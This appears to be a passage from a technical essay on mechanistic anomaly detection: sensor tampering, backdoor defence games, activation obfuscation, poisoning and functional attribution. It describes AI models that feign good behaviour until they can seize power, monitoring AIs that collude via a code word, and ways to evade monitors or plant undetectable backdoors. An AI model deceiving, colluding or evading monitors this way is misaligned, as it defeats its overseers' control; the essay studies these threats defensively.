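In one objection, a robber tries to take the diamond with a swarm of tiny robots, which appeared in no trusted case. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's robots down, and the diamond falls back into place before it has left the vault. Matolcsi doubts that any definition could count this as the usual reason for the diamond's safety and still count tampering with the cameras as unusual. Matolcsi expects false alarms whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill, whereas others at ARC expect them only in more outlandish situations. Without a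 working algorithm, nobody can test who is right. In a reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a member of ARC listed false positives among the three kinds of objection that seemed most important.

ARC conceded in 2022 that a detector might flag a clever new defence as readily as tampering. In ARC's example of an AI guarding a diamond, if the trusted set contains no attempted thefts, stopping a thief is a new reason for the diamond to appear safe.

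ARC's main answer is to test only part of the chain of causes. Xu and Filan discussed a case in which an AI that had protected a diamond by building walls must beat the devil at chess to keep it. Xu agreed that playing chess was probably a different mechanism. But the owner doesn't care why the diamond is still in the vault, so Xu only wants it to appear on camera for the normal reason, which is that it is there.

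### Why half-finished tampering would help

ARC sees no way to distinguish the diamond's presence from the other steps that lead to the image when there is only one camera. A second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, makes this possible in principle. Suppose the diamond is present in half of the trusted cases, so each sensor reports it half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would report it in a quarter of cases. Instead, both report it in half, and the diamond's presence explains why they agree so often.

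ARC would then look for the explanation that accounts for as little as possible of the agreement in a new case. The explanation must still account for nearly all of the agreement in the trusted set, and for each sensor's reading separately in the new case.

Under these conditions, a new defence passes the test. The explanation has to include the fact that the defence kept the diamond safe, because it can't account for either sensor reading otherwise. It also has to include the fact that a safe diamond makes the sensors agree, which it needs to account for the trusted cases. Together, these two facts explain why the sensors agree in the new case.

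If somebody has forged both the camera image and the plate's reading, the explanation can include each forgery but leave out the connection between them, because joint forgeries were too rare in the trusted set for that connection to be necessary. The agreement between the two readings then remains unexplained, and the detector flags the case.

Matolcsi describes a more concrete version of the idea, in which developers delete some of the AI's planned actions and use a model to predict what the sensors would show. If the plan was to protect the diamond, deleting the step that locks the door may let the thief in, but every sensor will then show that the diamond is gone. If the plan was to tamper with the sensors, deleting half of it may leave a forged image on the camera and nothing on the pressure plate, a contradiction that is evidence of tampering.

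Matolcsi considers this clever but sees several problems with it. A plan with 30 actions has more than a billion possible subsets, although an efficient search might avoid checking them all. An AI could also hire someone to forge everything, and deleting that one action would leave no half-finished forgery. ARC would respond by deleting parts of the explanation of why the plan works, but Matolcsi never understood how this would be done. The method also adds a new source of false alarms. If a thief tries to forge every camera image and an honest AI protects every camera, deleting half of the AI's actions leaves some images forged and others genuine. By Matolcsi's account, ARC recognised this weakness and had no solution.

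The basic idea has a little experimental support. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* describes a probe that learned to separate trusted cases from cases in which the measurements contradicted one another. The probe sometimes also detected complete tampering, where every measurement was positive and the diamond was gone. ARC is cautious about relying on hidden tampering to resemble visible tampering, and its *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes situations in which it would not.

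The argument from half-finished tampering doesn't apply to most misuse. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a poison hasn't faked a sensor reading, so removing part of the request or the reply produces no contradiction. Developers could still borrow the idea of testing only one step, by letting the model understand a request in any way but checking whether it decided to comply for its normal reason. FrameShield is a rough attempt at something similar, since it ignores the request's goal and examines the part of the activations that is supposed to change the decision.

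### A deceptive model that acts for its usual reason

Matolcsi also questions whether mechanistic anomaly detection would catch a model that pretends to be well behaved until it has a chance to seize power. ARC's example is a video-prediction model with the goal of maximising the number of paperclips. It predicts accurately during training because it has concluded that it must do so to survive, but once in use it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion.

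ARC hopes that the two behaviours have different mechanisms. In training, the model's answers vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays the same. During the rebellion, its answers vary with its strategy. If a detector flagged the change, developers could shut the model down and retrain it on that case. ARC acknowledges that this would not be enough if even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

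Matolcsi replies that the model might have the same reason for both behaviours, which is to gain as much power as possible in the long run. If "the usual reason" is defined broadly enough to include this motive, the betrayal counts as normal, but a narrow definition brings back false alarms about harmless novelties. The model may also have committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage during training, in which case the betrayal would not be entirely new.

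Jenner (2024), in *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, addresses the same worry by requiring a more detailed explanation. "The model pursues its own goals" does not explain why it chose one output over another. A good explanation also has to cover why the model expected that output to serve its goals, and Jenner hopes that this would have to include whether the model believed it could take over. In the trusted cases the model always believed it could not, but during the betrayal it believes it can, so the betrayal is anomalous.

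This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the two behaviours have the same explanation. "It seeks power" is too vague to reproduce a model's outputs, which an explanation in ARC's sense must do. But a more detailed explanation contains more conditions that can change for harmless reasons, as with the model that had never seen a date in 2024. Developers would need an explanation detailed enough to include the belief about taking over, but not so detailed that every change in the model's other beliefs is flagged as an anomaly, and nobody has shown how to find that level of detail.

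A further difficulty is that the trusted set may come from AI systems that are already conspiring. In Jenner's example, AI systems that monitor one another secretly want to stage a coup and agree on a code word that only a real conspirator would use. A monitoring AI normally stays silent because it has found nothing wrong, but during the coup it stays silent because it has recognised the code word. An anomaly detector might notice the difference. Jenner still calls it scary to use conspirators' behaviour as the trusted set, and would rely on the detector alone only with great confidence in the method.

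Christiano's more recent account of how models might go wrong, *Returning to ARC*, makes the objection harder to dismiss. It describes models that seek reward and avoid behaviour they expect to be penalised. Such a model may eventually escape human control because doing so would let it cheat without a penalty. Christiano sees no surprising conceptual change between a model that hacks a company to earn reward and one that would try to take over a government. Jenner's answer still applies if the model has to form a new belief about what it can get away with. But if its attempts just become more ambitious as it becomes more capable, there may be no clear point at which the reason for its behaviour changes.

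### Different reasons that look the same

Even when two reasons are different, a detector may be unable to tell them apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses the Fermat test for prime numbers as an analogy. To test a number n, one raises a random smaller number a to the power n and checks whether dividing the result by n leaves a remainder of a, which it always does if n is prime.

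A few non-prime numbers also pass, whatever the value of a. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17), which passes because 2, 10 and 16, the numbers one below its three factors, all divide 560. A prime passes simply because it has no smaller factors, but you can't tell from the calculation which reason applies.

Mathematicians have since found tests that can tell these numbers from primes. ARC worries that training could find the equivalent of the Fermat test but not of a better one. The model would then predict smiling people both when people are happy and when somebody has tampered with the cameras, and nothing inside it would distinguish the two. ARC estimated a chance of about 20% that some formal version of the claim "different mechanisms can always be told apart" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If the claim is false, harm probes and human interpretation of the network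 may fail in the same situations as anomaly detection, because they also need some detectable difference.

### Broad trusted sets

A more practical way to handle harmless novelty is to make the trusted set very broad. Jenner points out that people can sometimes establish with enough effort that nothing went wrong in a particular case, even if they can't check every case. Developers could then collect verified cases from so many situations that they would be willing to flag everything else. In one of Jenner's examples, AI systems run a small company and an auditor checks their work. The trusted set comes from periods when the owner monitored the company closely, and an anomaly leads to a more thorough audit than usual. If even that audit couldn't establish what had happened, the owner might have to assume that something had gone wrong.

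Broadening the trusted set can reduce false alarms. In the MOOD tests, adding 20 Swahili conversations removed most of them. But every addition could also include bad behaviour by mistake. Matolcsi thinks it is probably impossible to build a set that is diverse enough and still free of misbehaviour by the AI.

Broadening the trusted set can make a detector miss misuse, even if every added example is harmless. Suppose trusted requests have a variance of 1 along a direction that reflects how much a request concerns malware, and a request to write malware lies 4 from the average. Its Mahalanobis distance is 4, so a detector with a threshold of 3 flags it. The developers then add enough legitimate questions from security engineers to the trusted set to raise the variance to 4, while the average stays the same. The engineers set off fewer false alarms, but the harmful request's distance falls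 to 4/√4 = 2, and the detector no longer flags it.

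## Does giving up a fixed harm concept remove the evasion problem?

Broadening the trusted set accidentally lets some harmful requests through, and an adversary will deliberately look for requests that get through. An anomaly detector has no harm direction for the adversary to avoid, which is the main reason to hope that it would be harder to evade than a harm probe.

### The case for anomaly detectors

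The Mahalanobis distance responds to every direction in which trusted cases vary, so to get a low score, an adversary has to keep the whole pattern of activations close to normal, not just the one direction that a linear probe reads.

Matching trusted activations conflicts with the adversary's goal. If the activations at one layer exactly matched those of a trusted request for every token, the later layers would compute the same thing and the reply would be the same, apart from randomness in word choice. To get a harmful reply, the adversary needs activations that differ from the trusted ones somewhere. Evading a harm probe conflicts much less with the adversary's goal.

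### The accepted region

A fitted anomaly detector is also a fixed rule, which accepts some activations and flags the rest. Let A be the set of activations it accepts, and let H be the set of activations that some input can produce and that lead the model to do harm. Evasion is impossible only if A and H do not overlap. Training without harm labels changes which activations are in A, but it does not guarantee that none of them are also in H.

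For a linear probe, A is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. For the Mahalanobis distance, A is a bounded ellipsoid. In the earlier example with two activations, the probe accepted an infinite half-plane, while the anomaly detector accepted an ellipse with an area of about 38. A smaller region leaves an adversary less room, but it can still contain harmful states that the probe would flag.

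A bounded region can also leave room for large changes when there are many dimensions. In the earlier example of a layer with 3,072 activations and a Gaussian distribution, a false positive rate of 1% puts the threshold for D² at about 3,257, which is 185 above the average. A case could then lie nearly 14 standard deviations from the average in one direction, while being typical in every other, before the detector flagged it. If a smaller change is enough to produce a harmful reply, A and H may overlap.

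Lowering the threshold would shrink A, but A would still overlap with H because some harmful requests are worded identically to harmless ones.

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey et al., 2024) found that both harm probes and anomaly detectors could be evaded. Attacks that evaded the anomaly detector often evaded some harm probes too, but the reverse did not hold. This asymmetry is roughly what the geometry would suggest, since activations close to normal will often fall on a probe's safe side, while most of that side is far from normal. On a harder task, evasion reduced the model's accuracy.

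Researchers who build defences still considered the weakness unsolved in 2026. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* describes it as common to all methods that analyse activations, and tries a different approach for that reason. On a model trained to hide its backdoor, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.94 for a simple backdoor that the model had learned well. Another activation-based detector still reached 0.91 on the hidden backdoor, so a backdoor can be hidden better from one detector than from another.

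### A game between an attacker and a defender

Experiments can show that particular detectors fail, but not whether a better one could succeed. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the general question as a mathematical game about backdoors. The game uses a class F of functions that take a string of n bits and output 0 or 1. For a language model, the output could be whether the model complies with a request. The game has five steps:

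1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D selects an input x*, the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with the trigger x*.
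5. The defender has to accept the case if it received f and reject it if it received f*.

The defender has a complete description of the function it received and can check its output on random inputs from D. If the attacker chose an f* that breaks the rules, the defender wins whenever the coin selects f*. Christiano and colleagues call F ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

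The defender has no definition of harm and no examples of backdoors. It must judge whether the function's output on one input fits the function's ordinary behaviour, which makes the game a simplified version of anomaly detection. The random inputs serve as a trusted set, although up to a fraction ε of them may be contaminated.

The defender judges one input at a time because finding a backdoor by examining the model alone can be infeasible. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed how to plant backdoors in certain models so that no efficient inspection could distinguish the backdoored models from clean ones. A monitor has an easier task because it only has to detect when an input activates the backdoor.

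### Why the trigger has to be random

If the attacker could choose the trigger, defence would generally be impossible. The attacker would find two functions that agree on almost every input and use an input on which they differ as the trigger. Either function could equally well be the original, so the defender would have no basis for rejecting one and accepting the other.

The attacker also must not see the trigger before choosing f. Suppose the inputs are strings of 20 bits, of which there are about a million, and each function in F outputs 1 on a single string. An attacker who knew x* could choose an f that outputs 1 only on x*, and an f* that outputs 1 only on some other random string. These functions differ on just two inputs, and switching from f to f* removes an existing backdoor instead of inserting one. Whether the defender receives f or f*, it sees a function that outputs 1 on one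 random string, along with another random string to judge, so it can only guess and the attacker wins.

The random draw in between prevents this. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes it as a simple stand-in for whatever actually distinguishes a good model from a bad one, such as how the model reasons about whether it is still in training.

### How rare the backdoor has to be

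The defender's chances depend on ε and on how flexible the class F is, as measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in F can assign every possible combination of 0s and 1s.

A threshold function on a line outputs 1 for numbers at or above a cut-off and 0 for numbers below it. A single number can get either output, depending on the cut-off, but no cut-off gives 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. The class of threshold functions therefore has VC dimension 1. At the other extreme, the class of all functions on N inputs has VC dimension N, because it contains every combination of outputs. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters.

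For a defender with unlimited computing power, Christiano and colleagues prove that F is ε-defendable with confidence tending to 1 if and only if

ε = o(1/VC(F))

This means ε has to become vanishingly small compared with 1/VC(F) as the inputs get longer. They also show that if d is the VC dimension, the best strategy wins with a probability of at least 1 − 15dε, and no strategy can guarantee more than 1 − ½(d − 1)ε. Neither limit falls below 50%, because the defender can always guess.

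| VC dimension | Largest share of inputs changed (ε) | Best strategy wins at least | No strategy guarantees more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 98.5% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |

When f and f* are both thresholds on a line, the attacker can rarely choose an f* that the rules allow. Suppose D spreads the inputs evenly between 0 and 1, f has a cut-off of 0.5, and ε is 1%. If the trigger is 0.8, f outputs 1, so f* needs a cut-off above 0.8 to output 0. f and f* would then disagree on every number between 0.5 and 0.8, or 30% of inputs. The attacker can stay within the 1% limit only if the trigger is within 0.01 of f's cut-off, which happens 2% of the time. Even a defender that accepted everything would win at least 99% of games.

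With the class of all functions, the attacker can always make a permitted change that the defender can't detect. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely inputs and ε is 1/1,024. The attacker sets each output of f by tossing a coin, then makes f* by changing only the output on the trigger. The outputs of f* also look like coin tosses, so the changed one looks like the others. The defender can do no better than guess, however much computing power it has.

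The difference arises because a few examples on either side of an input almost determine a threshold function's output there. When any function is allowed, the output on the trigger can't be predicted even from the other 1,023 outputs, so there is no normal output for the trigger to depart from.

### Detecting a backdoor by relearning the function

In the strategy behind the general result, the defender tries to predict what the original function would have output on the input in question. It bases the prediction on a random sample of other inputs and the received function's outputs on them. It repeats this with many new samples and rejects the input if more than half of the predictions differ from the received function's actual output.

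The sample must be large enough to learn from, but small enough that it probably misses the inputs on which f and f* disagree. A method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth makes predictions from m − 1 examples with an error rate of at most d/m. Christiano and colleagues set m to about 1/(5ε), so that each sample has at most about a one-in-five chance of containing a disagreement. The majority vote then removes almost all the effect of the samples that do contain one.

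Suppose d is 10 and ε is 1 in 100,000. Then m is about 20,000, the predictions have an error rate of at most 0.05%, and with enough votes the defender loses at most about 0.15% of games. If ε were as large as 1/d, m would be only d/5, and the guarantee on the predictions would be useless.

The Alignment Research Center calls this strategy "distillation plus ensembling" because the defender trains new models on the old one's outputs and combines their votes. When ε is small enough, the attacker's function has to be very strange, and the new models are more normal versions of it.

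Christiano and colleagues also describe a strategy in which the defender, rather than starting from scratch, picks a random function similar to the one it received and checks whether the two agree on the input. In theory this gives a slightly weaker guarantee, but they consider it more promising for real backdoors. It requires sampling only one function, and developers might approximate it by making small random changes to a model's parameters.

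### When the defender has limited computing power

The prediction method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth takes exponential time, so it is useless for large problems. A practical defender has to run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length and of 1/δ.

A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples to find a function that is probably almost always right. Thresholds on a line are efficiently learnable, since the algorithm can use the smallest example with an output of 1 as the cut-off. Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, as long as ε is small enough. The defender uses the same vote as before but replaces the slow prediction method with the efficient learning algorithm.

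This could still require a lot of computation. To guarantee that the defender loses no more than 1% of games, the proof uses predictions with an error rate of at most 0.17% and has the defender collect 922 votes, each from a newly learned function. Developers would not retrain a large language model 922 times, although they could reuse the retrained copies for many requests. Fewer copies might be enough in practice, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee the result.

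Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and follows the branch that matches its value until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Christiano and colleagues consider trees with a limited number of leaves, and assume that all inputs are equally likely. The defender rejects any input that reaches a very deep leaf.

Suppose f outputs 0 on the trigger and f* outputs 1. Any input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees also gets 0 from f and 1 from f*. Such inputs have to be rare, so the trigger's leaf must be deep in at least one tree. That tree is probably f*, because the attacker chose f before the trigger was known, and random inputs seldom reach the deep leaves of a tree of limited size. If the trees have 1,000 leaves and ε is below 1 in 10 billion, the defender can win at least 99% of games by rejecting every input that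 takes 17 or more checks.

This strategy evaluates the tree once, on the given input, and needs no other examples. The team calls it mechanistic because it depends on how the function arrived at its output. Of the strategies in the paper, it most resembles mechanistic anomaly detection, since an output that comes from a deep leaf was produced for an unusual reason.

The same idea is harder to apply to formulas built from logic gates such as AND and OR. A defender could check whether any gate receives an unusual combination of inputs, but Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that would pass this check. The original formula outputs 1 when the last two input bits are both 1, and the backdoored version also outputs 1 when every input bit except the last is 1.

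The obvious version of the backdoored formula has a part that becomes active only when all the bits before the last are 1. With 31 bits, this happens for about one random input in a billion, so the part would be easy to notice. But an equivalent formula spreads the check over many gates, and each possible combination of inputs to a gate occurs at least an eighth of the time. A detector that scored gates one at a time would find nothing unusual on the trigger, because each gate does something common and only the whole sequence is rare. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might first rewrite the formula in a form that exposes the rare part.

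### Why general circuits cannot be defended efficiently

Boolean circuits are networks of logic gates that can express essentially anything a neural network can. Christiano and colleagues prove that polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable, assuming that two cryptographic tools exist. The first is one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is efficient indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles circuits so that no efficient observer can distinguish the scrambled versions of two circuits with the same behaviour.

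The original function f in the proof is a scrambled circuit for a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. After the trigger x* is drawn at random, the attacker makes a "punctured" key, which gives the right output on every input except x* and reveals nothing about the output on x*. The attacker then builds a circuit that uses the punctured key on all other inputs and returns a hardcoded wrong output on x*, and scrambles this circuit to produce f*.

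The proof uses a third circuit to show that the defender can't tell f* from f. This circuit is the same as f* except that its stored output for x* is correct. It behaves exactly like f, so the scrambling makes the two indistinguishable. The defender can't tell it from f* either, because the correct output for x* looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key. So no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing.

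This resembles the class of all functions, where the defender also has to find one changed coin toss. A defender with unlimited computing power could break the cryptography and recover what the output should have been, but an efficient one can't. The result covers every efficient strategy that uses the circuit and its behaviour, including those that compute statistics from the activity of its gates. In this game, a detector without a concept of harm can still be evaded, even if it has full access to the function's internals.

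The defender would win if it knew the original secret key. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, concludes that defenders may need to study a model's training data and watch the model during training, when the backdoor is inserted. ARC has since built its plans around this idea. One of its researchers writes that extracting everything a finished model has learned may be infeasible, but that recording each new structure as it forms during training could avoid this problem.

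### Backdoors planted through training labels

In the impossibility proof, the attacker writes the backdoored function directly. Many attackers could only add altered examples to a model's training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor planted this way can't have the same protection if information about the trigger enters training only through the labels of the altered examples.

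A backdoor depends on a rule, V, that decides which inputs are triggers. The attacker trains the model on examples labelled according to V, and the backdoor works if the model then follows V on new inputs. The attacker's training procedure is therefore a learning algorithm for V. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises triggers about as well. If V is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, the attacker can't train the model to follow it either. Keeping a secret key doesn't help, because the key can affect the model only through the labels.

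Kaneko tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the backdoored models followed the rule on new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy. Defenders who trained on the same number of labelled examples recognised triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy.

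A harder rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added up the results, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The attacker and the defender both scored about 50% on this rule, which is chance. The backdoored models still scored 82% to 87% on their own training lists, so they had memorised many examples without learning the rule. Kaneko also tested three published backdoors, which use sentence structure, writing style or patterns of words as triggers. The attacker's accuracy averaged between 79% and 90%, and the defender's between 80% and 88%.

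These results are encouraging for developers who already have examples of the trigger, perhaps from testing or an earlier incident. For other developers, finding examples may be the main difficulty. In another test, the backdoor activated only when the input contained every string on a list of up to ten. Kaneko had the defender find likely triggers with an existing search tool and label them from the backdoored model's responses. This worked about as well as having the true labels when the trigger was one or two strings, but most runs failed when it was ten.

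Kaneko's theorem is therefore more relevant to detectors that learn from labelled examples than to anomaly detectors, which are supposed to catch a trigger the first time it appears. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the parameters directly, tamper with the randomness used in training, or design the training inputs around a secret key.

### What applies to jailbreaks

In a jailbreak, nobody has altered the model, and the adversary chooses the input. We can still describe this in terms of the game. Let f* be the real model, and let f be an ideal version that refuses every request it should. The two agree on almost all ordinary requests, and the jailbreak is an input on which they differ.

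The defender's guarantees do not carry over to jailbreaks, because they all depend on a random trigger. The relearning strategy, for example, would catch a jailbreak only if new models trained on the real model's ordinary behaviour refused it, as the ideal version would. But the new models may well share the real model's weakness, in which case their vote would match its answer and the jailbreak would go undetected.

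The Alignment Research Center has the same doubt about deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well during training so it can misbehave later. It considers the condition on ε reasonable here, since training would correct a model that misbehaved often. But the trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning, and a model trained from scratch could go wrong in the same way as the first.

The symmetry argument also applies to jailbreaks. A defender who knows only that two functions agree on almost every input can't tell which is right when they disagree, and needs some other information to decide. A definition of harm can provide this, because it favours the function that refuses. An anomaly detector has to find the difference in how the model computes its answer. Giving up the harm concept removes a fixed target for the adversary, but it also discards information the defender could have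 used.

The impossibility result for circuits applies less directly to ordinary jailbreaks, because it requires an attacker who can build the model, and an ordinary user can't. Christiano and colleagues also think normal training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as their construction, although they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. Kaneko's result doesn't apply to ordinary jailbreaks, because nobody used labelled examples to install the weakness.

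The Alignment Research Center proposes studying other versions of the game. In one, the attacker may choose any trigger that meets a condition that takes a lot of work to check. This would be closer to a jailbreak, where the attacker can choose any harmful request and it may take a lot of work to establish that the request is harmful.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some language models have harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are messages that take a set amount of computation to open. The model has time to open the message, but a much faster filter can't detect that the prompt contains one.

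Filtering the output doesn't always solve the problem. For any language model, Ball and colleagues construct another model and a standard of harm under which all the new model's outputs are harmful, yet no efficient filter can tell them from the original model's outputs. This holds even if the filter runs longer than the model.

The models in these proofs are contrived, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge, so the results don't show that filters for existing models must fail. The results also apply only to filters that have no access to the model's internals while it runs. An activation-based detector can use what the model has already computed, including any message it has opened, so the proof about fast prompt filters doesn't rule out such a detector. The detector would still have to identify that the opened message was harmful or that the model had done something unusual in opening it.

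## Can anomalies be detected without reading activations?

If a detector does not read activations, an adversary cannot evade it just by making the activations look normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, published in April 2026, describes a method that makes many small random changes to a model's weights and records how each change affects the model's confidence in its answers. If two answers depend on the same weights, the model's confidence in them should rise and fall together. If its confidence in a new answer moves independently of its confidence in the answers to all the trusted examples, the new answer probably comes from a different mechanism.

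Like Christiano's definition, this approach asks whether the trusted cases account for the new one, not whether the new one looks like them.

### How functional attribution works

Developers start with the trained weights, w*, and divide the trusted set into two parts. One part guides the changes to the weights, and the other provides reference examples. The model first answers every reference example and every test case as usual, and these answers then stay fixed. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts its own fixed answer when its weights are w. For an answer of T tokens,

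ℓ(w) = −(1/T) · Σ log p_w(token)

where p_w(token) is the probability that the model gives to each token after the prompt and the earlier tokens. The loss is 0.11 if every token has a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if every token has a probability of 0.5. Nobody needs to know whether the answer is correct.

The weights then change in small steps:

w_(t+1) = w_t − (ε/2) · [nβ ∇L(w_t) + γ(w_t − w*)] + √ε · η_t

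Here η_t is random noise, with a separate value for each weight, and ε sets the step size. L is the average loss on a small batch from the first part of the trusted set. The gradient term moves the weights towards values that predict trusted answers well, and the γ term pulls them back towards w*. nβ and γ set the strengths of these two terms. This procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.

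At each step, the detector records the loss on every reference example and every test case. After 1,000 steps, each has a list of 1,000 losses. For each test case, the detector correlates its list with each reference example's list, averages the correlations, and flags the case if the average is low.

### An example with three perturbations

Suppose the detector makes only three changes to the weights and has one trusted example. It compares this example with an ordinary request and with a request that contains a backdoor trigger.

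| Case | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Loss 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary request | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Triggered request | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

The simplest measure of whether two losses move together is their covariance. To compute it, multiply the two deviations from the average for each perturbation, add up the products, and divide by one less than the number of perturbations. For the ordinary request this gives

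[(−0.2)(−0.1) + (0)(−0.1) + (0.2)(0.2)] / 2 = 0.03

and for the triggered request

[(−0.2)(−1.1) + (0)(1.9) + (0.2)(−0.8)] / 2 = 0.03

The covariances are equal, although only the ordinary request follows the trusted example. The triggered request's loss varies so much that a slight match counts for as much as the ordinary request's close one. Correlation corrects for this by dividing the covariance by both standard deviations:

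ρ = Cov(ℓ, ℓ′) / (σ σ′)

The standard deviations are 0.2 for the trusted example, 0.17 for the ordinary request and 1.65 for the triggered one. The correlation with the trusted example is therefore 0.87 for the ordinary request and 0.09 for the triggered one, and a threshold of 0.5 would separate them.

Three perturbations are far too few in practice. If the losses follow bell curves, about one in six unrelated pairs will reach a correlation of 0.87 by chance. In a test on an image classifier, detection was unstable with fewer than 100 perturbations and levelled off at about 250.

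### The influence function behind the score

The covariance comes from research on influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, give the classical formula for the influence of a training example z on the loss for another example z′:

IF(z, z′) = −∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

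The gradients are taken with respect to the weights, not the activations. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the training loss curves. If a model has a single weight, the curvature is 4, and both examples have a gradient of 2, the influence is −(2 × 2)/4 = −1. Adding 0.01 to z's weight in the training loss would lower the loss on z′ by about 0.01.

This formula does not work well for large neural networks. The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has 64 billion billion entries. It also has no inverse, because many changes to the weights leave the training loss the same. Kreer and colleagues avoid the Hessian by considering a whole distribution of weights near the trained ones:

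p(w) ∝ exp[−β Σ ℓ_k(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²]

Weights are more probable if they predict the training examples well and lie close to w*. The influence is then a negative covariance over this distribution:

BIF(z, z′) = −Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)]

If z counts for more, weights that give it a low loss become more probable. If z′ also tends to have a low loss at those weights, its average loss falls too. The random steps in functional attribution draw weights from approximately this distribution.

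In Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, the most strongly correlated tokens included translations such as "She" and "elle", and pairs such as "3" and "three". Kreer and colleagues used correlation for these comparisons because a few examples with highly variable losses can dominate raw covariances.

The anomaly detector uses the measure for a new purpose and reverses its sign, so that a high score means the examples move together. The trusted examples don't have to come from the model's training data, because the detector only compares how they and the test case respond to the same changes.

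### Why a hidden mechanism might respond differently

The theoretical argument for the detector concerns where a backdoor sits among the model's weights. When the changes to the weights are small, each loss changes approximately in a straight line, and the covariance between two losses is about

Cov(ℓ, ℓ′) ≈ Σ_i g_i g′_i / (βλ_i + γ)

The sum runs over directions in weight space. For each direction i, λ_i is the curvature of the trusted loss, and g_i and g′_i are the slopes of the two losses. Even a small movement in a sharp direction, where λ_i is large, makes the model worse on trusted examples, while movement in a flat direction hardly changes the trusted loss.

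Normal behaviour should depend mainly on the sharp directions. A backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, so it probably depends on flat ones. If normal and backdoor behaviour share no directions, every product in the sum is zero, and so is the covariance.

Suppose a model has one sharp direction with a curvature of 99 and one flat direction with a curvature of 0, and β and γ are both 1. Products of slopes then get a weight of 1/100 in the sharp direction and 1 in the flat one. If a trusted example has slopes of (3, 0) and a triggered request has slopes of (0, 2), their correlation is 0. If the slopes overlap slightly, as with (3, 0.1) and (0.5, 2), the correlation rises to 0.34. Small slopes in flat directions have a large effect because the random steps move the weights much further there.

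The derivation assumes that the trained weights lie at a minimum of the trusted loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Real networks do not meet the second condition, so the paper presents the argument as a geometric intuition, not a proof about the models it tests.

The researchers tested this intuition on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could compute its full Hessian. They trained it on clean images of digits and then planted a backdoor. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the gradient for clean images, measured by squared length, but it took 1,605 directions to contain the same share for triggered images. The weight changes that installed the backdoor also lay mostly in flatter directions.

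However, most of the separation between clean and triggered images must come from the signs of the slopes rather than from these differences. If all the signs matched, clean images would have a correlation with the trusted ones only about 7% higher than triggered images would. Slopes for clean and trusted images tended to have the same sign, but the signs matched less often for triggered and trusted images, so more of the products cancelled out.

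### Normal skills can also be separate

A low correlation is evidence of a different mechanism, but that mechanism may be harmless. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) trained a small transformer on modular addition and modular division, using different symbols for the two tasks to encourage separate mechanisms. In theory, tasks that depend on entirely separate weights should have a covariance of zero. The measured covariances between addition and division problems clustered narrowly around zero, while those within each task were much larger. Problems that divided zero by another number formed a small, separate group.

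This is good evidence that the measure can distinguish mechanisms, although Adam and colleagues could not confirm that the model computed the two tasks separately. However, an anomaly detector with only addition problems in its trusted set would flag correct division, even though both tasks were part of the model's normal work.

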